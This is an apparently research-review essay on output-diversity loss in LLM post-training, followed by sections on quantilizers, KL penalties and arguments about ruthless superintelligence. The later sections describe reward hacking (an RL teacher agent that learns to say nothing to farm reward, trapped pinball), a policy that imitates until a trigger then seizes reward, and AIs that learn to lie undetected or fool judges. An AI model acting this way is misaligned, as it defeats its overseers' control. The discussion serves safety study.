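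Character names show how hard it can be to stop models repeating themselves. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that names like Elara and Elias kept recurring. When the usual names were forbidden, the models repeated other names, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half. A better method had the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program chose among the sets, avoiding names the model had already overused. This cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. It worked partly because the program kept a record across stories, which neither a judge comparing pairs nor a single prompt can do.

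### Which stage narrows the output

In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, most of the narrowing happened before preference training, which is not what we would expect if typicality bias were the main cause of mode collapse. They measured the variety of poem continuations from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at different stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. DPO nearly halved the variety that was left, but fine-tuning on examples, which involved no comparisons, had removed more than twice as many percentage points.

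Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the losses in the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. They gave 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model the same prompts from 15 tasks, sampled 16 answers to each, and measured how different the answers were in meaning. These are the changes at each stage, as a share of the base model's variety:

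| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons in writing first) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training with different data. Think's fine-tuning used examples from just two AI models and reduced the variety of its output. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model and used examples from a wider range of sources, which brought back a median of 40% of the lost variety. Switching off Think's written reasoning didn't restore the variety of its answers.

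Part of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, which are not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, only 38% of the loss of variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

The conflict is clearest in fiction. For story prompts, the base model's 16 answers contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while Think's and Instruct's contained about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Someone who wants one story is therefore better off with Think or Instruct, though the repetition will be noticeable across 16.

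### When examples add variety

These results fit the claim that an exact imitator varies as much as its demonstrators, if we consider who the demonstrators were. A model fine-tuned on answers from two other AI models should become about as varied as those answers. According to the team studying character names, Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data.

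Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this on human data in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. The ghost-story writers choose the three types of premise 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so two of their premises are of the same type with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. The policy chooses those types 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, which gives 65%, or 1.4 times the human figure. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

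The gap between the two probabilities provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the people to the model. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so with enough data and a good enough fit, the model's variety has to approach that of the people it copies.

The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers to questions from three large opinion surveys that coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. After fine-tuning on enough survey responses, the ratios for all four models were close to 1, meaning their answers coincided about as often as people's. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions raised the low ratios and lowered the high ones towards 1.

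*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. In both studies, more data brought the model closer to its examples. The results look opposite because this one used ordinary instruction data, which covers a narrow range of content. A larger model can also fit narrow examples more closely. In the same paper, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones.

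One remedy separates what a text is about from how the model writes it. In pretraining, each document follows a short note on its topic and contents. Fine-tuning then trains the model to write good answers that match such notes, but doesn't train it to write the notes. Given a request, the model first writes a note and then an answer that fits it. The notes keep most of the variety the model learned in pretraining. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned model with 2.5 billion parameters and its base model.

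Even good human data may not be enough to keep a model's output diverse. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that fine-tuning narrows output. They attribute this to models neglecting rare patterns in the examples and forgetting earlier knowledge, and they propose a training objective to counter both.

Unlike imitation, preference training doesn't aim to reproduce the variety of any group of people. More comparisons from biased judges only bring the model closer to a policy that is itself too narrow. In practice, the amount of narrowing varies a lot. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked models each factual question ten times and counted the questions for which all ten answers were essentially the same. For Zephyr, that share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. For a version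 of Tulu 3 trained with DPO and RL, it was only 0.5%. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, DPO even made Think's answers slightly more varied on three mathematics and programming tasks.

### Whether the judge narrows too

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, which could make the problem worse. Training that makes a model write more predictably may also teach it to prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from every stage of training wrote very short stories, then judged pairs of stories from the other family.

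The writing did become more predictable. The trained models' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2, and 24 to 25% less for Zephyr, as measured by a base model from the other family. Almost all of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning.

Training hardly changed which stories the models preferred. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so the true shift could be somewhat larger, up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a judge preferred less predictable writing or the work of models at a later stage.

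A different problem appeared when the judges were asked which story was more creative. One check paired a story with the same words in random order. The two base models chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but every trained judge failed. One chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". All the judges passed when asked which text was better. A developer who used a judge with this flaw to reward creativity might train a model to write nonsense.

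The researchers then tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. They raised the sampling temperature or picked the less predictable of several ordinary stories, but some of the resulting stories contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and they preferred the more predictable one in six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that typicality bias is hard to isolate because the more predictable stories a small model can write may often be better.

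Telling Zephyr to write something with a probability below 10% didn't make its stories any less predictable. It wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may well be likely choices for a language model asked for something improbable. Verbalized sampling might still have helped, since it involves requesting several answers at once and works best with larger models.

### Rewarding novelty directly

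Instead of hoping that judges will reward originality, developers can build it into the training objective. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed how much each comparison counts in DPO. They multiplied the usual loss for a pair by

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the four scores describe the answer that people preferred, and the λs set how much each score matters. Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty depends on how widely the meanings of its words are spread, compared with those other answers. Surprise is high when another language model finds the answer improbable, so it favours the kind of text that typicality bias works against. A separate reward model supplies the quality score.

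This weighting makes the model learn more from the cases in which people chose something unusual, but it never turns a rejected answer into the preferred one. The diversity and novelty scores also compare an answer with answers outside the pair, which a judge who sees only two texts can't do.

The data came from psychological tests of creativity, such as finding new uses for a rope, in which trained or volunteer raters had scored people's answers. The researchers turned the scores into about 42,000 comparisons and trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both wrote more novel, varied and surprising answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models trained with ordinary DPO on the same data also beat those three, so much of the improvement came from training on judgements of creativity instead of general helpfulness.

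In one test, models completed the sentence "At a sleepover we". GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all wrote about building a pillow or blanket fort. The model trained for surprise wrote "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland", which is less typical, but not everyone would call it better.

The automatic tests favoured the new models because they measured novelty, diversity and surprise in the same way as the training. A human test is more convincing: in 320 comparisons of completed sentences, people found the model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than the original model, versions trained with fine-tuning or ordinary DPO, and GPT-4o. But the test covered only four prompts, and the researchers used their automatic scores to choose which answers people saw.

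Training for novelty had drawbacks. Adding the quality score made answers better but less novel, varied or surprising, and people found the model trained on all four scores slightly less creative than the one trained without the quality score. On NoveltyBench, a separate set of open-ended requests, the new models set a record for novelty, but the version with only supervised fine-tuning scored higher for quality. The researchers also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless requests, perhaps partly because the training data included tests of malevolent creativity.

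### Readers who preferred the imitation

Close imitation can also produce writing that people like. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training as the writers, and 131 general readers, compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

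The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for quality and for closeness to the author's style. General readers had no clear preference about style, but they chose the AI text for quality in 61% of comparisons. This fits the idea that many judges like familiar prose, but the support is weak because general readers agreed so little with one another.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the writers. This is supervised imitation of one writer, applied to a model that had already had other training. Both groups of readers now preferred the AI's excerpts. The estimated chance that they would choose one was about 74% for style and 58 to 61% for quality. An AI-text detector recognised 97% of the earlier excerpts but only 3% of the new ones, which contained fewer of the clichés that had made the earlier ones detectable.

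The human writers were imitating the same author, so the result doesn't show that people prefer imitation to originality. The excerpts were also short, and a voice that impresses readers for 450 words might become tiresome over a whole novel.

The study shows that more imitation can make a model's writing less like that of other models. The result depends on whom the model copies. If one writer in ten came up with all the original ghost-story premises, a model that copied everyone would offer them 10% of the time, while a model that copied only that writer could offer them almost every time. This wouldn't require a reward model, but someone would first have to decide that this was the writer worth copying.

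## Staying close to human behaviour while optimising for a goal

Copying only the tenth of writers whose premises readers like best is a mild form of optimisation. The model writes better stories than it would by copying everyone, but still only stories that a person might have written. Some proposals for safe AI apply this idea to actions in general. They let a system pursue a goal but keep it close to human behaviour, to limit the damage an error in the goal can do.

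### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it needs a score for each action and a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

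MIRI gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Suppose that fund managers choose between four plans with the probabilities below:

| Plan | Profit | Fund managers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a bit of everything | 5% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy familiar shares | 7% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
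| Find a badly priced share | 20% | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 500% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The maximiser always causes the crash. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it ten times as often as the managers do, but it usually finds the badly priced share, which the managers find only about one time in ten.

The limit on harm follows from the way the quantilizer samples. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a. An action that makes the cut has its probability divided by q, so that the remaining probabilities add up to one. An action on the borderline gets less than that, and the rest get zero. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q, and for any event E, adding up the actions that lead to it gives

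Q(E) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ D(a)/q = D(E)/q

With q = 0.01, a disaster that human behaviour would cause once in a million decisions happens at most once in ten thousand. This holds however badly the designer chose the score, because the score only determines which actions are kept. The same reasoning limits expected harm, which is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best strategy among those with this kind of limit on expected harm. A designer who knows only that human behaviour is safe on average can't tell which actions are dangerous, so they must limit how much more likely any action becomes than it is under human behaviour. A quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions to that limit and drops the others.

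A cruder method is to draw N actions from an imitator and take the one with the highest score. A disaster can happen only if at least one of the N actions would cause it, so it is at most N times as likely as with a single draw.

### Good ideas are rare too

The 1/q limit applies to desirable events as well as harmful ones. With q = 0.01, an idea that a person would have once in a million attempts comes up at most once in ten thousand. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* compares taking over the world with solving problems in quantum chemistry. A random good person is very unlikely to do either, so a model that samples one plan that such a person might make is safe but not much use for chemistry.

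The post suggests prompting the model to write as a good and extremely capable person, so that it could perform as well as the best humans. But this changes the base distribution, so the guarantee is then relative to extremely capable people, who may also be better at causing harm.

How much this matters depends on how rare the good idea is. If 10% of ghost-story premises are original and the score ranks them highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 offers an original one every time. The new code in the Unique Games proof is a harder case, because experts had worked on the problem for years without proposing it. If the probability of a human proposing such an idea is one in a trillion, multiplying it by 100 raises it only to one in ten billion. A designer could make q much smaller, but would then have to accept an equally large increase in the risk of disaster.

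### When the bound is weaker than it looks

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, each of which a person would take 1% of the time. The person would cause it once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 can make every step 100 times as likely, which would make the disaster certain. If it chose a plan for all five steps at once, the risk would be at most one in 100 million, but it would need a good model of how people make whole plans.

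Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the limit on expected cost also assumes that hidden effects, meaning those the score leaves out, are not too good. Suppose people choose equally often between ten actions whose hidden effects average −1. If no hidden effect is positive, the worst can't be below −10. But if nine of the actions each have a hidden effect of +100, the tenth could have one of −910, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might choose it every time. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee about average performance, although the limit on how likely any given disaster becomes still applies.

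Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, so an RL agent parked on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. In another, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forwards and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and keep scoring. Carey trained the quantilizers by behavioural cloning on the highest-scoring human attempts.

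On the true objective, the quantilizers beat the RL agents in all three tasks. They did worse than plain imitation in two tasks and clearly better only in the robot task, and then only with the strictest setting, q = 0.01. Quantilizing didn't help in pinball, the only task where the guarantee about average performance applied. Part of the problem may be that a strict quantilizer has little data to learn from. For example, the best eighth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about 48 games.

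### The price of an unlikely behaviour

RL recipes for language models more often rely on the KL penalty. To see how well it limits harm, suppose the reference policy shows some behaviour with probability p. A new policy can make that behaviour certain with the least KL divergence by keeping only the reference policy's outputs that show it and dividing their probabilities by p. The KL divergence is then log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that is 13.8 nats, or about 0.014 nats per token in a 1,000-token answer.

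The penalty for departing from human behaviour grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. A one-in-a-trillion behaviour adds 27.6 nats, only twice as much as a one-in-a-million behaviour. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, this reduces the policy's score by 2.76, so the policy would still adopt the behaviour if it raised the reward by more than that.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. But a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone gives much weaker protection. It allows a policy to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%, while the quantilizer can't raise it above 0.01%. KL divergence is an average, so nearly all of it can come from one behaviour.

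The designer also has to decide how strongly to penalise departures from the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty keeps the policy's performance close to that of a weak reference policy, while a weak penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from AI judges. They left out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, those scores kept rising while a stronger judge's ratings started to fall.

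A KL penalty also can't separate good changes from bad ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied programs that check answers and accept some wrong ones. If a group of right answers and a group of wrong answers, all accepted, could switch correctness without changing anything the training process observes, no method that relies only on those observations can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the right ones. Moya and colleagues therefore had some of the accepted answers audited for correctness. In a language model, this extra information reduced errors and made correct answers more common.

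### What a careful imitator can't rule out

So far we have treated the reference policy as human behaviour, but in practice it is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the KL penalty unreliable. Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, had previously argued that imitation by itself is probably safe. The two positions are compatible because an imitator may rarely do anything inhuman when we sample from it, while an RL agent can seek out those rare actions.

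Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation training keeps the divergence from human to imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from policy to imitator small, but neither limits the divergence from policy to human. Suppose a person never deletes a customer's files, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1% because its data don't rule it out. If the policy is identical to the imitator, the divergence from policy to imitator is zero, but the divergence from policy to human is infinite.

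The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs possible programs by the universal prior, which favours short ones. One program might describe a fund manager accurately. A slightly longer one imitates the manager until the fund first holds a billion pounds, then does whatever earns the most reward. The two programs make the same predictions until the fund reaches a billion, so no amount of data from before then can favour either. If the exception takes Δ extra bits to write, the second program still has 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

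Once the fund does reach a billion, an RL agent can follow the second program. This costs at most about Δ bits of KL divergence, where a bit is about 0.69 nats and

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

Here K is the length of the shortest program for a given object, U is the goal, and E is the event that triggers the switch. The last term covers a number used in the search for a good plan, which is the target reward v times the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant d covers the code for the search. If Δ were 20 bits, the penalty would be 13.9 nats, about the same as for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

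The formula doesn't depend on how safe the manager is or how long the agent continues after the switch. More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

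The theorem shows that a policy can earn high reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. To conclude that such a policy would be harmful, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent could get nearly the maximum reward only by unsafe means, such as taking control of the reward itself, and that it is clever enough to find them. The theorem also concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real system is, and a neural network might give these exceptions far less weight, or far more.

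### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. An RL agent chose the teacher's words, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

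With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Empty replies are so short that the agent could collect many of these rewards. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

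With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the original model of human text would do with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed closer to the model than to human text. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of them and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

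Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make the agent behave more normally. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. Developers who watch only the average per token could therefore miss a large change at the start.

The experiment supports the claim that an RL agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. It doesn't test whether the best plan for a realistic goal would be simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The reward was also poor from the start. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper suggested that a penalty should also depend on whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal. Each silence after the first few is easy to predict, but a lesson where nobody speaks is still very odd.

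### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the one from the online imitation theorem, which never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the correct model stays on its shortlist. A policy that stays within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. It may still do things the demonstrator would do very rarely, because a limit of 13.8 nats is loose enough for a policy to always take an action that the demonstrator takes one time in a million.

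This imitator still requires far too much computation for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to approximate it with several separately trained networks where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might overlook the same possibility. Because the system has to avoid radically inhuman behaviour, it could also miss some of what a superhuman system might achieve. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible performance.

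Another commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. We can reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria even if we would never have taken the steps it took, so rewards may extend to new situations better than imitation does. The reply was that if we can extrapolate from past rewards, we can probably also extrapolate from past behaviour to what would be normal in the new situation.

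The objection is right that a person can recognise a cure for malaria without knowing how to find one. But rewarding a system for finding a cure does little to rule out unacceptable methods, which is what staying close to human behaviour is meant to do. There is little reason to keep a system's moves human in a task with few side effects, such as chess, but staying close to human behaviour matters more when finding a cure requires experiments on people.

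### Byrnes on ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes doubts that any compromise of this kind can last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he considers an AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent whole fields of science. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice.

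Byrnes contrasts imitation with what he calls consequentialism. He thinks imitation gives language models nearly all their abilities. An imitator isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies aren't. A consequentialist AI searches for actions that achieve its goals, as RL agents and planning programs do. Byrnes expects such an AI to treat people's welfare and rules as irrelevant unless they affect those goals. An AI with the goal of making a person happy might drug them, and one trained not to lie might learn to lie without getting caught.

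Byrnes then argues that superintelligence requires the second kind. If language models keep relying mostly on imitation, they will never get far enough beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that does. Otherwise, someone will find a way to take language models that far, which he thinks would require the full power of consequentialism. Either way, he argues, the resulting AI will be ruthless unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. He expects the first outcome. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make the second look more likely than he thought, although solving problems that people have posed is still far from founding new sciences.

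Byrnes explains why imitation would lose its influence by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make progress as humanity did, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he thinks their errors would build up until the process went wrong. If they kept whatever worked, success would increasingly shape them, and human text would influence them less. The limits described above could weaken in the same way if developers kept making the latest policy the new reference, because each round could add another 4.6 nats or another factor of 100.

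People are an obvious counterexample, since they pursue goals and invented science, and most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes agrees, but he attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and says nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent. He is working on this problem and thinks it probably has a solution.

One commenter replied that a perfect imitator of people would also invent writing and science, and would do so with human social instincts. If language models can't do this, they are imitating people badly, and better imitation might produce human-like goal-seeking. This is a strong reply to the claim that imitation can't go far beyond its data even in principle. It is weaker against Byrnes's practical argument that a frozen model can't copy years of learning.

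### Character training as a counterweight

Another commenter thought developers could preserve a model's good character by continuing character training, which teaches a model to act on a description of the character they want, such as an honest and considerate one. If developers kept mixing in this training as the model learned, its influence wouldn't have to disappear. The model could also check new ideas against its existing values, as people do when they notice that chasing a target has led them away from what they wanted. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that this would be enough for AI with roughly human abilities, but was less confident about superintelligence.

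Byrnes answered that character training works because of how people write. In human text, someone who promises to be honest usually goes on to be honest, so a model that starts from that promise tends to do the same. If people had always lied after making the promise, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect honesty to follow the promise.

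Developers could instead use a judge that never changes. Byrnes thinks a model under strong optimisation would learn to fool it, and that under weak optimisation, with something like a KL penalty, the corrections would eventually be too small to bring the model back.

Both sides are guessing about a system that nobody has built, as Byrnes acknowledges. But developers could test his argument on a smaller scale by alternating long periods of RL with a fixed amount of character training. If he is right, each round of character training should restore less of the original behaviour than the one before.
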